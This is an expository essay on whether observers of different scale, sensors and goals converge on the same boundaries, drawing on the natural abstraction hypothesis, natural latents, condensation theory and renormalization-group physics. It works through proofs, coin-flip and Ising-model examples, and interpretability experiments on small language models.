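# Do the boundaries that observers converge on depend on their scale, sensors and goals?

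## The question and the ideas it rests on

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It is the conjecture that very different minds looking at the same world will divide it into much the same things, because some summaries of the world are far more useful than others. If so, almost any capable learner would single out people, trees and chairs. How far this holds depends on what the learners have in common, since they may differ in the scale at which they observe, their sensors and their goals.

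An observer that tracks molecules mostly registers matter entering and leaving the body. In *Variation in human water turnover associated with environmental and lifestyle factors*, Yamada, Zhang, Henderson and colleagues (2022) used measurements of 5,604 people from 26 countries to estimate how fast the body replaces its water. Each subject drank about 100 millilitres of water enriched with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the researchers tracked how quickly the marked water left the body. Adults between 18 and 40 replace 9.9% of their body water a day, give or take 3 percentage points. At that rate, half the water in a body is gone within a week, and about a twentieth remains after a month. In the Weizmann Institute's *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021), Ron Milo and Ron Sender also found that about 330 billion of the body's 30 trillion cells die each day and that roughly as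 many new ones replace them. Most of these short-lived cells are blood cells, but some cells in the brain and heart last a lifetime.

Another observer sees at the scale of limbs and faces and detects none of this traffic. It sees an object that keeps its shape from day to day, whose parts move together, and whose next movement depends heavily on its last.

The third observer receives only payment records, each with an amount, a time, and the two accounts involved. Its data contain no bodies. Someone who pays with two cards looks like two payers, and a couple with a joint account looks like one.

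The observer of limbs clearly has reason to treat the person as one thing. The payments observer might too, if it wants to forecast spending, because two cards with the same owner will both be used less when the owner loses a job. An observer of molecules can also find the body. Yamada and colleagues' calculation treats the body as a single pool. Marked water spreads through the pool and then leaves it at a steady proportional rate, and multiplying the pool's size by that rate gives the litres that pass through each day. But an observer that follows water through a city may have as much use for cisterns and boilers as for people.

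### Information, latent variables and coarse-graining

Four terms from probability theory and physics recur in this subject. Suppose two nurses count a patient's pulse during the same minute, one at each wrist.

*Mutual information* is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, measured in bits. If the count at the right wrist is equally likely to be any of 64 values, and the count at the left wrist determines it exactly, the two share six bits, since 2⁶ = 64. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

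Two quantities are *conditionally independent* given a third if neither helps predict the other once the third is known. For example, two nurses counting the same patient's heartbeats may each miscount. If their errors are unrelated, one nurse's count doesn't help predict the other's once the true number of beats is known.

A *latent variable* is a quantity in an observer's model that the observer does not see directly but that explains patterns in what it does see. For example, the heartbeat is a latent variable for the nurses, who feel only wrists.

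*Coarse-graining* replaces a detailed description with one that treats many detailed states as the same, as when a nurse records a pulse as "72 a minute" instead of the time of each beat.

### Abstraction as information at a distance

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He defines an abstraction of a system as the information about it that is relevant far away. A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox you need only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned. Similarly, if you know a resistor's resistance and the current through it, tracking the motions of its molecules won't help you predict those of molecules in a distant component, because noise in between wipes out the other information. Formally, f(X) is such a summary of X if P(Y|X)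 = P(Y|f(X)) for any Y that is far from X. The summary is useful when it is much smaller than X.

In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described the world as a large graph of causes and effects and drew nested layers around the system of interest. Each layer is a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which all influence between inside and outside has to pass. "Far away" means many layers out, not simply many metres. Information about the centre can only shrink or hold steady from one layer to the next, because each layer can pass on only what reached it.

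The interviewer, Daniel Filan, then asked for the right summary of a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting a television cartoon and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth answered that the layers can extend outward along either beam, and that different directions may yield different abstractions. He added that one can also drop the layers and ask which regions of the world share information with the house. Still, he had granted that the summary an observer can obtain depends on its location, even before its sensors or goals are considered.

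Wentworth divided the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds the information relevant far away.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

He regards the first two as empirical and convergence as partly something to prove mathematically. A later exposition, *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), gives the basic reason to expect convergence, which is that a mind using such summaries can predict well without tracking a huge number of low-level variables.

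Some of the sub-claims could be true while others are false. A newsletter summary in the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an early test on an artificial network of randomly connected variables. The information linking two distant regions of 110 variables each had between three and ten dimensions, depending on how one counts. This result supports abstractability, but it is almost no evidence for human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

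Wentworth's argument from infants has a different weakness. He said on the AXRP podcast that there are about 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and everything else, yet a baby learns the word from one or two examples. Babies must therefore start with a strong bias about which groupings deserve a word. But that bias could come from the structure of apples or from the structure of human brains, and only the former would lead a very different mind to the same concept.

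*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety work, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on these ideas. It lists a paper by Wentworth and David Lorell on natural latents, a stricter version of the idea. A natural latent is a latent variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another and that an observer can work out from any single part.

### Boundaries, units and the ways observers differ

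A *boundary* here is a division of the world into inside and outside where a few variables at the division carry nearly all the influence between the two. Skin is a fair example, because most of what passes between a person and their surroundings goes through the senses, mouth, lungs and muscles. Boundaries can be better or worse, since "few" and "nearly all" are matters of degree. A *unit* is whatever a boundary encloses and an observer treats as one thing, such as a cell, a person, a household or an account.

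The laws of physics include no special barrier at the edge of a person. Wentworth made this point about agents in general on the AXRP podcast, and concluded that the line between an agent and its environment is a product of abstraction. But not every line is useful. Filan mentioned a philosophy seminar example, an object made of a random piece of Jupiter, a random piece of Mars and a random piece of somebody's hat. No small set of variables mediates that object's interactions with everything else, and an observer gains nothing by tracking it.

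Observers can differ in their grain, sensors and goals. *Grain* is the smallest difference in space, time or quantity that an observer can register, so an observer of molecules has a finer grain than an observer of limbs. Sensors determine which quantities an observer can detect. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of the hypothesis, describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera. Only the system with the colour camera acquires a concept of blue. Goals determine what an observer gains from a distinction it can draw. In another example from the critique, two systems play a game on a small grid of black and white squares. One system's score depends on the top and bottom halves of the grid and the other's on the rim and the middle, so each would come to think in terms of the regions that determine its own score.

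In nature, scale, sensors and goals rarely vary one at a time. A honeybee has different eyes and needs from a person, and a far smaller brain, a point conceded in the critique's discussion of bee dances. Equipment also matters, even within one species. A commenter on Wentworth's post described how traditional Polynesian navigators imagine a third island to the side of their course and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency harbour, but it need not exist.

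### Finding a boundary and using it

Much of the disagreement over the hypothesis comes from failing to distinguish whether an observer can find a boundary from whether it has reason to use it. A *privileged* boundary for an observer is one it uses in preference to others it could also find.

In the comments on his post, Wentworth says that values affect which of the available abstractions a mind picks up, but not which are available. An alien that watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface, for example, would probably form no concept of a tree. He also expects the available abstractions to be roughly discrete, so that a mind either has the concept of a tree or lacks it, and no other natural concept is only slightly different. He illustrates this with points scattered in six clumps. One algorithm may find six clusters, another three columns and another two rows, but none will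 find a smooth range of intermediate answers. Another commenter doubted this and expected concepts to shift continuously with small changes in a system's values, training or senses.

The scatter of points is more troubling for persons than Wentworth's use of it suggests. Dividing the points into two rows is a good answer. If persons are like the six clumps, an observer of economies may settle on the rows and never have a reason to split them, even though the clumps are there to find.

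*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that similarities between two systems explain nearly all of their convergence on a concept. It allows that an objective set of abstractions might still exist, just as general relativity may be the right account of gravity even if not every intelligent creature comes to believe it. But showing that systems will converge on the objective set would also require proving that it is the most useful one.

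In his reply, Wentworth named a failure to converge under different goals and constraints as one of the clearest things that would falsify the hypothesis. He limited this to systems that need fairly general abilities and have acquired them, since narrower or weaker systems will use only some of the natural abstractions. So the hypothesis is about which abstractions capable generalists use, as well as which are available. A bank's fraud detector has to be good at only one thing, so it could lack any representation of persons without refuting the hypothesis.

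Using a category can also change which boundaries there are to find. One commenter observed that if influential agents adopt an otherwise arbitrary category, it starts to matter for predicting distant events, and Wentworth agreed. For example, an account number begins as a bookkeeper's convenience, but once banks, tax offices and courts act on it, nobody can forecast payments well while ignoring it.

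AI safety researchers have a practical interest in this question because some proposals would have an AI system respect the boundaries of persons, which it can hardly do without representing persons. The same concern applies to human values generally, since people care about other people, trees and cars, and hardly ever about the states of particles. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's agenda, sets out the hope that, if the environment largely fixes which abstractions a system learns, engineers might find an accurate representation of human values inside the system's model of the world and direct its behaviour towards that. The group calls this far from a sufficient plan. It would also require the concept to be present in the model that the system actually runs on, so a boundary that the system merely could have found would not help.

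### What different kinds of evidence could show

Wentworth proposed first simulating something realistic in fine detail and computing what information survives at a distance. A researcher would check whether the result is compact and whether people recognise it, then train a learner in the same environment and look inside it for the same summaries. The final test would be to apply such an algorithm to the real world and see whether it returns familiar objects.

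The existing evidence is more scattered, and most of it bears more on one question than on the other. Theorems show what follows for observers who meet certain conditions, but not whether any real observer meets them. Physics has worked cases in which most detail provably stops mattering as the description gets coarser, which is evidence about the summaries available at a given scale. Algorithms that search raw data for units are the most direct test of how units are found, provided they aren't told in advance what the units are.

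Trained neural networks come closer to showing which concepts are useful, because a concept that a network relies on internally helps it do its task. But a network trained on photographs with English captions is rewarded for learning the categories of English, as one of Wentworth's commenters pointed out, so its agreement with people may reflect the captions more than the world. This is less of a problem for networks trained on molecules or galaxies, and for animals, although an animal with unfamiliar senses usually has unfamiliar needs too. Biologists who disagree over what counts as one organism are a rarer kind of case, because they share a species and often their instruments, and differ mainly in what they want to explain. Commercial data systems are evidence about use almost by definition, because a company that pays to combine scattered records into persons, or chooses to leave them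 as accounts, shows which unit was worth the money for its purpose.

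## Theorems on when two observers' concepts can be translated

The mathematics behind the natural abstraction hypothesis began with the way information fades over distance. In the game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line until little of it is left. In *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth modelled the physical world as a very long line of this kind. Call the original message M₀ and what the nth player hears Mₙ. As with nested Markov blankets, the mutual information I(M₀;Mₙ) can never rise along the line. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has nearly done so, each further step loses almost no information about M₀, so the later steps must pass on almost perfectly any information that survives over a long distance.

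Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player mishears one time in ten. After one whisper the listener has 0.53 of the original bit, and after ten whispers less than 0.01. But if the message is a sentence and nobody drops or adds a word, the last player still hears the right number of words, however long the line is.

Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* (2023) writes out the proof for variables with finitely many values. Let f(Mₙ) be the probabilities that someone who has heard Mₙ should assign to the possible values of the original message, M₀, and let g(Mₙ₊₁) be the probabilities that the next listener should assign after hearing Mₙ₊₁. If the next whisper loses no information about M₀, both listeners should assign the same probabilities, so f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1. Wentworth calls an equation like this a deterministic constraint. Conserved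 quantities in physics, such as the energy of a gas in a sealed box, are the standard examples.

Information can also survive when no single carrier keeps it. Wentworth imagines cutting two copies of a piece of string, each slightly off, and throwing the original away, then cutting two copies of each copy, and so on. After 16 rounds there are 65,536 strings. If a typical cut is off by σ, any one of these strings is off by about 4σ, because it carries 16 independent errors, but their average is off by only about σ. So what an observer can learn from far away depends on how much of the distant layer it can observe.

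A commenter on the post found the theorem close to a tautology, since you can obviously predict M₀ as well as possible if you keep the right probabilities for it, and you can't keep losing information forever. One would like a short list of quantities such as pressure and volume, but the theorem provides no way to find them. Wentworth had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that there would usually be few deterministic constraints, but he later conceded that this may not be true in general.

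In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who had formalised several of Wentworth's proofs, also objected that his theorems concerned infinite limits, whereas people use abstractions in finite systems. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the same complaint about a related theorem. He had built an example in which the mutual information in the infinite system was not the limit of its values in larger and larger finite ones. He couldn't see what anyone could learn about windows from such a theorem, since there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that the finite case was what mattered and said he had underestimated how hard it would be.

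### Natural latents

By then Wentworth had shifted his focus from distance to redundancy. He now treated an abstraction as information that many separate parts of a system all carry. You can work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, if you know the patch's distance from the axle, whereas the velocity of a single atom is recorded nowhere else. His first definition used resampling, which repeatedly picks a variable at random, erases it, and draws a new value based only on the other variables. Information about the starting state can survive only if the remaining variables still carry it after each erasure.

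Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave a version that works for as few as two variables. Alice and Bob observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space or two periods of time. They make identical predictions about them but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob happens to use. The answer rests on the two conditions that define a natural latent, here called Λ:

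- *Mediation*: I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≈ 0. Once you know Λ, neither part helps you predict the other.
- *Redundancy*: H(Λ|X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ|X₂) ≈ 0. You can work out Λ from either part alone.

Bob's latent has to meet only the mediation condition, which amounts to fully explaining how the two parts are related.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post, has a helpful image for this, in which the mediator is the only pipe between X₁ and X₂. Anything present at both ends must have gone through the pipe. Writing Λ for Bob's mediator and Λ′ for Alice's redundant latent, the proof in the exact case takes four steps:

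1. Because Λ′ is redundant, Alice can compute it from either part: Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).
2. Fix a value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. But these are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. If it had two possible values, two independent draws would sometimes differ.
4. So for each value of Λ there is exactly one value of Λ′, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

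Real cases are approximate. Suppose the mediation error I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is at most ε_med, and that each part leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ′. For two parts, the standard rules for entropy give

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁,Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) + ε_red.

The remaining term can only grow if we add X₂ to Λ′, and it then splits in two:

I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

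Altogether H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red, which is Wentworth and Lorell's bound. Small errors in the conditions lead to small errors in the translation. The bound doesn't require taking any quantity to infinity, which answers the objection about infinite limits, at least for this theorem.

If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each latent determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept under different labels. If only Alice's is natural, Bob may know a great deal that she doesn't, but her concept is still a function of his.

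Conversely, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ provides no further information about it. He can also use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to compute it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This argument also shows that the guarantee holds even if Bob's latent is only a raw recording of X₁. Alice's concept is then a function of the recording in the same sense that a person's whereabouts are a function of the pixels in a photograph. The theorem therefore covers concepts that an observer could find, even if, like Bob, he may never compute them.

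Wentworth and Lorell have only an informal argument that an observer would use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel would tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that can't rely on any one input would tend to track it. Soares was less hopeful. He guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a great many natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind attends to would depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives.

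### The same latent at different grains

Whether a latent is natural can depend entirely on the size of the parts. Suppose a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with equal odds, and X₁ and X₂ are two batches of n flips. The bias is always a perfect mediator, because once you know it, one batch doesn't help predict the other. But its redundancy, meaning how well a single batch determines the bias, depends on n. The best guess from one batch is that the coin favours whichever side came up more often. The table gives the error rate of that guess, the uncertainty that one batch leaves about the bias, and the resulting bound on H(Λ′|Λ).

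| Flips per batch | Wrong guesses | Uncertainty left by one batch | Bound for any mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.72 bits | 1.44 bits |
| 9 | 2% | 0.084 bits | 0.17 bits |
| 25 | 0.04% | 0.0017 bits | 0.0034 bits |

The coin is the same in every row, and its bias contains only one bit, so a bound of 1.44 bits guarantees nothing. With 25 flips in a batch, any latent that explains the relation between the batches must determine the bias almost completely.

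Wentworth and Lorell worked through a harder case, in which the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. A batch gives the bias only to within about 0.03, so the exact bias isn't redundant, but whether the coin favours heads nearly is. One batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, mostly because of coins that are close to fair, so any mediator determines that majority to within 0.12 bits. Natural latents don't always exist, and in this case the exact bias makes the batches independent but isn't fully redundant, while knowing only that the coin favours heads doesn't make them independent.

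Solid objects behave like the two-valued coin, with atoms as the flips. An atom in an iron chair at room temperature jiggles at roughly 200 metres per second in any given direction, so its velocity reveals almost nothing about whether someone is pushing the chair across the room at one metre per second. Averaging over N atoms shrinks the noise by a factor of √N. A cube of iron a hundredth of a millimetre wide contains nearly 10¹⁴ atoms, and their average velocity matches the chair's to within a few hundredths of a millimetre per second. An observer can therefore measure the whole chair's motion from any visible patch, and can find the chair by looking for patches that move together, but not by comparing single atoms at a single moment.

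For the observer of payments, a single purchase is like a single flip, and a year of purchases on one card is more like a long batch. A year of purchases can reveal the owner's payday, home town and holidays, and the owner's other card may well reveal the same things. Something like a person could then be a natural latent over card histories but fall far short of being one over single purchases. A household could also be a natural latent over card histories, since a married couple's cards would share a home town and holidays.

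### Where the observer enters

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have already agreed on how to divide what they observe into parts. A different division can give a different latent. For example, if the parts are patches of one chair, the information they share includes that chair's motion. If one part is the left half of every object in the room and the other is all the right halves, the shared information includes the motion of every object.

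Chan, Lang and Jenner had already raised this dependence on the choice of variables. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a strongly preferred division into variables, because influence travels locally. He argued that it would be odd to define a variable that mixes the states of five distant patches of space, and that an evolving creature's senses wouldn't usually detect one. He thought the remaining freedom in how to describe each local patch makes no difference to the result. Jenner was unconvinced. Physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, which seems reasonable but isn't local. Many small local changes of description can also add up to a global one.

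Locality helps more with chairs than with payments, because a ledger has no obvious equivalent of neighbouring patches of space, and its designer decided what counts as an account.

Both conditions also depend on how finely an observer measures each part. Coarser measurement can't harm mediation, because two blurred signals never share more information than the originals did, but it may destroy redundancy. For example, an observer that rounds speeds to the nearest ten metres per second won't notice that the chair is moving. Finer measurement can't harm redundancy, but it may break mediation by revealing further connections between the parts that the old latent doesn't explain.

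An observer of molecules would find such connections throughout a human body. It could learn the body's genome from almost any cell with a nucleus, while the observer of limbs can't detect the genome at all. Both observers could pick out roughly the same body, one by the genome its cells share and the other by the movement of its parts, but they would draw its edge in slightly different places. For instance, a transplanted kidney moves with the body but carries the donor's genome.

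Finally, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the same observables, although the theorem tolerates some error in mediation and redundancy. Those observables, X₁ and X₂, don't have to include everything either agent sees. For example, an observer with a colour camera and one with a black-and-white camera could both model brightness. The theorem would then apply to any natural latent over patterns of brightness, which might include an object's shape and motion, but it would leave open whether the black-and-white observer has anything corresponding to blue.

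The observers of limbs and of payments share almost no observables. They might still arrive at related concepts, since someone who loses a job may spend less and leave the house at different times. But neither observer has a model of both kinds of data, so the theorem doesn't apply.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) gives an upper limit on how often learners trained under different conditions agree. Suppose two networks trained independently under condition A learn exactly the same structure with probability p, and two trained under condition B do so with probability q. Then one network from each condition will match with probability at most √(pq). For example, if p is 80% and q is 50%, at most about 63% of mixed pairs can match. Agreement within each group doesn't guarantee any agreement between them. Networks with colour cameras could all learn one structure, while networks with black-and-white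 cameras all learn a different one.

### Condensation

A chair's patches share information about its temperature and material as well as its motion. The natural latent contains all the shared information, and any relabelling of it is just as good. Chan, Lang and Jenner criticised the theory for not addressing how a mind would encode an abstraction. A gear's speed of rotation and its temperature are both redundant, but so is any product of powers of the two, and nobody thinks in terms of such products. Wentworth agreed and said that encoding had become his main line of work.

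Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, offers a partial way to divide up the bundle. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it bears on. When a guest arrives with several questions, the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. To keep the amount of text they fetch low, the clerks should write down shared information once and tag it with exactly the questions it concerns.

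Kirchner (2026) worked out a small example in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is one of two words from that topic. A clerk who stores the words separately needs two bits for each, and so fetches four bits to answer a question about two of them. Together those two words contain only three bits, so the clerk has fetched the topic twice. If the topic is stored in a separate notebook tagged with all three words, every question can be answered by fetching the minimum number of bits. If that notebook is tagged with only the second and third words, a question about the first two takes four bits again.

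Eisenstat proved that if two schemes both reach the minimum for every possible set of questions, then for any set of observations, the notebooks tagged with all of them contain the same information in both schemes. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, showed that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result, with a single shared latent instead of a hierarchy. In their example, points are scattered in four clusters that form two groups. One variable holds the centre of each cluster and another the centre of each group, and a single point is enough to estimate its cluster's centre fairly well. Perfect condensation requires redundancy at every level, so any one observation must be enough to work out every latent that bears on it.

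This suits the payments observer better than a single latent, since in principle it can have one latent for each person's cards and another for each household's. It doesn't separate motion from temperature in the chair, because both concern every patch and so go in the same notebook.

Nested units also cause difficulty when they are close in size. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes an observer that models a tree with one latent for its overall shape and others for its branches. If the tree is much larger than any branch, the observer can miss a branch entirely and still recover the tree's shape, so the two concepts stay distinct. When the scales are closer, information can move between the concepts. Two observers may then divide it differently, so that each latent of one corresponds to a small set of the other's. Magnets at the temperature where they lose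 their magnetism are an extreme case, because they have patches inside patches at every size. The difficulty hardly arises for cells and bodies, because a body is vastly larger than a cell. But a household with four cards is only twice the size of a person with two, so two observers of payments could well divide the information between person and household differently.

Demski also has reservations that some data have no good condensation, even approximately, and that the theory counts the information fetched but not the computation done with it. The starting variables also reflect a conceptual scheme, so the result still depends on the choice of parts. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski notes that a version of the theory for strings of symbols can't find the bias of a coin from individual flips. Recording one flip takes a whole bit however biased the coin is, so a notebook about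 the bias can save bits only if the flips come in batches.

Experiments have lagged well behind the theory. When Chan, Lang and Jenner complained about this in 2023, Wentworth could cite only some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. More recent tests by Kirchner use the condensation score itself. He took 50,000 short windows of text, recorded the internal activity of small language models, including GPT-2 small, and extracted candidate concepts by several methods. These included a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are usually off and occasionally on, and principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which activity varies most. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder closed 86% of the gap between the score for storing raw observations and the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's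 stories, where "once upon a time there was a" links the words at successive positions.

The order reversed when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier. The sparse autoencoder used its few features for individual words, while the components made coarse splits that covered the whole list. A method's assumptions about what concepts look like affected which concepts it captured well.

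On random windows from the open web, no method did appreciably better than storing each piece of text separately. Kirchner attributes this to using positions in the window as the parts. The fifth position in one random window has no particular relation to the fifth in another, and he suspects that phrases or clauses would work better. He also notes that he hasn't tested the agreement theorem, and suggests doing so by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they assign the same concepts to the same observations.

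## Coarse-graining in physics: what stays relevant as the scale changes

Whether a coin's bias was a natural latent depended on how many flips went into a batch. Physicists have a general method, the renormalization group, for working out how a system's description changes as the observer's grain gets coarser. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) divides each step of the method into two parts. The first averages over the finest details, or sums them out, which leaves a model with fewer variables. The second rescales what remains for comparison with the original. Repeating the step produces a series of models for coarser and coarser observers, and physicists watch which parameters grow along the series and which fade.

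### A chain of spins

The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet. Each atom has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins tend to agree. The coupling K is the strength of this tendency relative to the disturbance from heat, so a hot magnet has a small K. In a one-dimensional chain, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to exp[K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + …)].

Suppose an observer can see only every second spin. To find the chain that this observer sees, add up the probabilities for both values of each hidden spin. For s₂, which sits between s₁ and s₃, the sum is

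exp[K(s₁ + s₃)] + exp[−K(s₁ + s₃)] = 2 cosh[K(s₁ + s₃)].

This equals 2 cosh 2K if the outer spins agree and 2 if they differ, so agreement is cosh 2K times as likely as disagreement. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would make agreement exp(2K′) times as likely. The visible spins therefore form another Ising chain, with exp(2K′) = cosh 2K. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, write this as K′ = ½ log cosh 2K, or equivalently tanh K′ = (tanh K)².

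In a long chain, neighbours agree with probability (1 + tanh K)/2. The table follows two chains through three steps.

| Distance between visible spins | Coupling, from K = 1 | Neighbours that agree, from K = 1 | Coupling, from K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 79% | 1.65 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 67% | 1.31 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 56% | 0.96 |

Seeing every eighth spin of the second chain is nearly the same as seeing every spin of the first. After a few more steps, the spins in both chains are as independent as coin flips. K = 0 is a *fixed point*, a value that the step leaves unchanged. The only other fixed point is an infinite coupling, which corresponds to absolute zero, and any chain above absolute zero ends up at K = 0. No summary of a spin in such a chain is useful to a distant observer, because the spin's influence doesn't reach that far.

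### The critical point in two dimensions

On a square grid, two distant spins can influence each other by many routes, and the outcome depends on the starting temperature. If K is below about 0.44, the coupling fades as it does in the chain. If K is above it, the coupling grows, and a coarse observer sees a magnet in which nearly all spins point the same way. At the critical value, the magnet looks statistically the same at every grain, with patches inside patches. This is another fixed point, but an unstable one, because the slightest change in temperature sends the magnet towards order or disorder.

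A *relevant* variable is one whose influence grows as the description gets coarser. In the two-dimensional magnet, the strength of an outside magnetic field is relevant, and so is the difference between the magnet's temperature and the critical temperature. Replacing each 2 × 2 block of spins with a single spin roughly doubles a small temperature difference, so a magnet 1% above the critical temperature looks about 2% above it after one step and about 8% after three. The influence of an *irrelevant* variable shrinks as the description gets coarser. A weak interaction between diagonal neighbours, for example, slightly shifts the critical temperature, but its other effects fade.

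Systems with very different details can therefore reach the same fixed point, which physicists call *universality*. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, list magnets, fluids at the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, and pairs of liquids about to separate as examples. These systems have the same *critical exponents*, numbers that describe how quickly quantities grow or vanish near the critical point. In the two-dimensional Ising model, the typical size of a patch is proportional to |T − T_c|^(−ν), with ν = 1, so halving the distance from the critical temperature T_c doubles the width of the patches.

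An *effective theory* describes a system at a given scale using only the variables that still matter. It can have very few parameters. In *Dreaming up scale invariance via inverse renormalization group* (2025), physicists trained neural networks to run coarse-graining backwards, from a few spins to many. Networks with three adjustable parameters generated spin configurations of a magnet at its critical point with reasonable critical exponents, although the samples didn't follow the exact critical distribution.

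### Choosing the variables that matter at a distance

In the chain we kept every second spin, but in two dimensions physicists usually take a majority vote in each block. *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017) proposes a general rule for what to keep. It divides the system into a block V, a buffer zone around it, and the environment E beyond the buffer. The coarse variable H is the function of the block that maximizes the mutual information I(H;E). This is close to Wentworth's definition of an abstraction, with a limit on the summary's size.

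Koch-Janusz and Ringel's algorithm receives sample configurations but no theory of the system. Given 2 × 2 blocks of the Ising model and one binary variable per block, it learned to set that variable by the block's average magnetisation, which is the standard choice. By repeating this coarse-graining step on magnets 128 spins wide, they located the critical temperature to within 1% and estimated the correlation-length exponent ν at 1.0 ± 0.15.

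Koch-Janusz and Ringel also tested their algorithm on the dimer model, a system whose best coarse variables look nothing like its parts. In this model, rods lie along the links of a grid so that every site touches exactly one rod. At large scales, the useful quantity depends on how the rods are arranged and behaves like an electric field. The algorithm recovered this field. When they added pairs of strongly linked spins that had no connection to the rods, the algorithm gave the spins almost no weight, despite their conspicuous pattern. A similar network trained in the usual way, to reproduce the statistics of its data, learned entirely different patterns, which shows that a network can learn to model its data without learning the variables that matter at large scales.

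The width of the buffer determines which correlations count as distant. Without a buffer, the algorithm would reward summaries for predicting spins right next to the block, and so for keeping local detail. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues proved in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (2020) that, for a system wrapped around a long cylinder, the best summary comes to depend only on the most relevant variable as the buffer widens. At the critical point, the signal from each quantity is multiplied by exp(−2πΔb) as it crosses the buffer. Here b is the buffer's width divided by the cylinder's circumference, and Δ is the quantity's scaling dimension, which is smaller for more relevant quantities.

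For the two-dimensional Ising model, Δ is 1/8 for magnetisation and 1 for local energy, which reflects how many neighbouring spins point the same way. If the buffer is a quarter of a circumference wide, 82% of the magnetisation signal and 21% of the energy signal get across, so an observer may have reason to track both. If it is a full circumference wide, only 46% and 0.2% get across, and almost all of what remains is magnetisation. A wider buffer therefore makes it clearer which quantity to track, but leaves less signal to track it with. Two observers of the same magnet could disagree about whether local energy is worth having a concept for because one of them is further away.

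Gordon and colleagues' result also bears on whether concepts are discrete, as Wentworth expects, or shift continuously. They used the information bottleneck, a method that trades the size of a summary against the relevant information it keeps. When relevant information is assigned little value, the best summary is empty. As that value rises, the summary stays empty until a threshold, where it begins to track one feature, and it adds more features at higher thresholds. This supports Wentworth's view for systems like these, although a feature's weight can still vary smoothly once the summary includes it. Gordon and colleagues add that features are relevant only relative to a task. Here the task is to predict the distant environment, E, and an observer with another aim would replace E with something else.

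Lenggenhager and colleagues showed that the best rule also depends on the system. In the chain, keeping one spin from each pair preserves the most information about distant spins, while a majority vote preserves the least. The sum of two spins has three possible values, which a single binary variable can't record. In two dimensions, removing spins immediately creates complicated long-range interactions, and majority voting works better. They also proved that if a block's coarse variable keeps all the block's information about its environment, then fixing that variable makes the coarse variables on its two sides independent, after summing out its immediate neighbours. This closely resembles the mediation condition for a natural latent.

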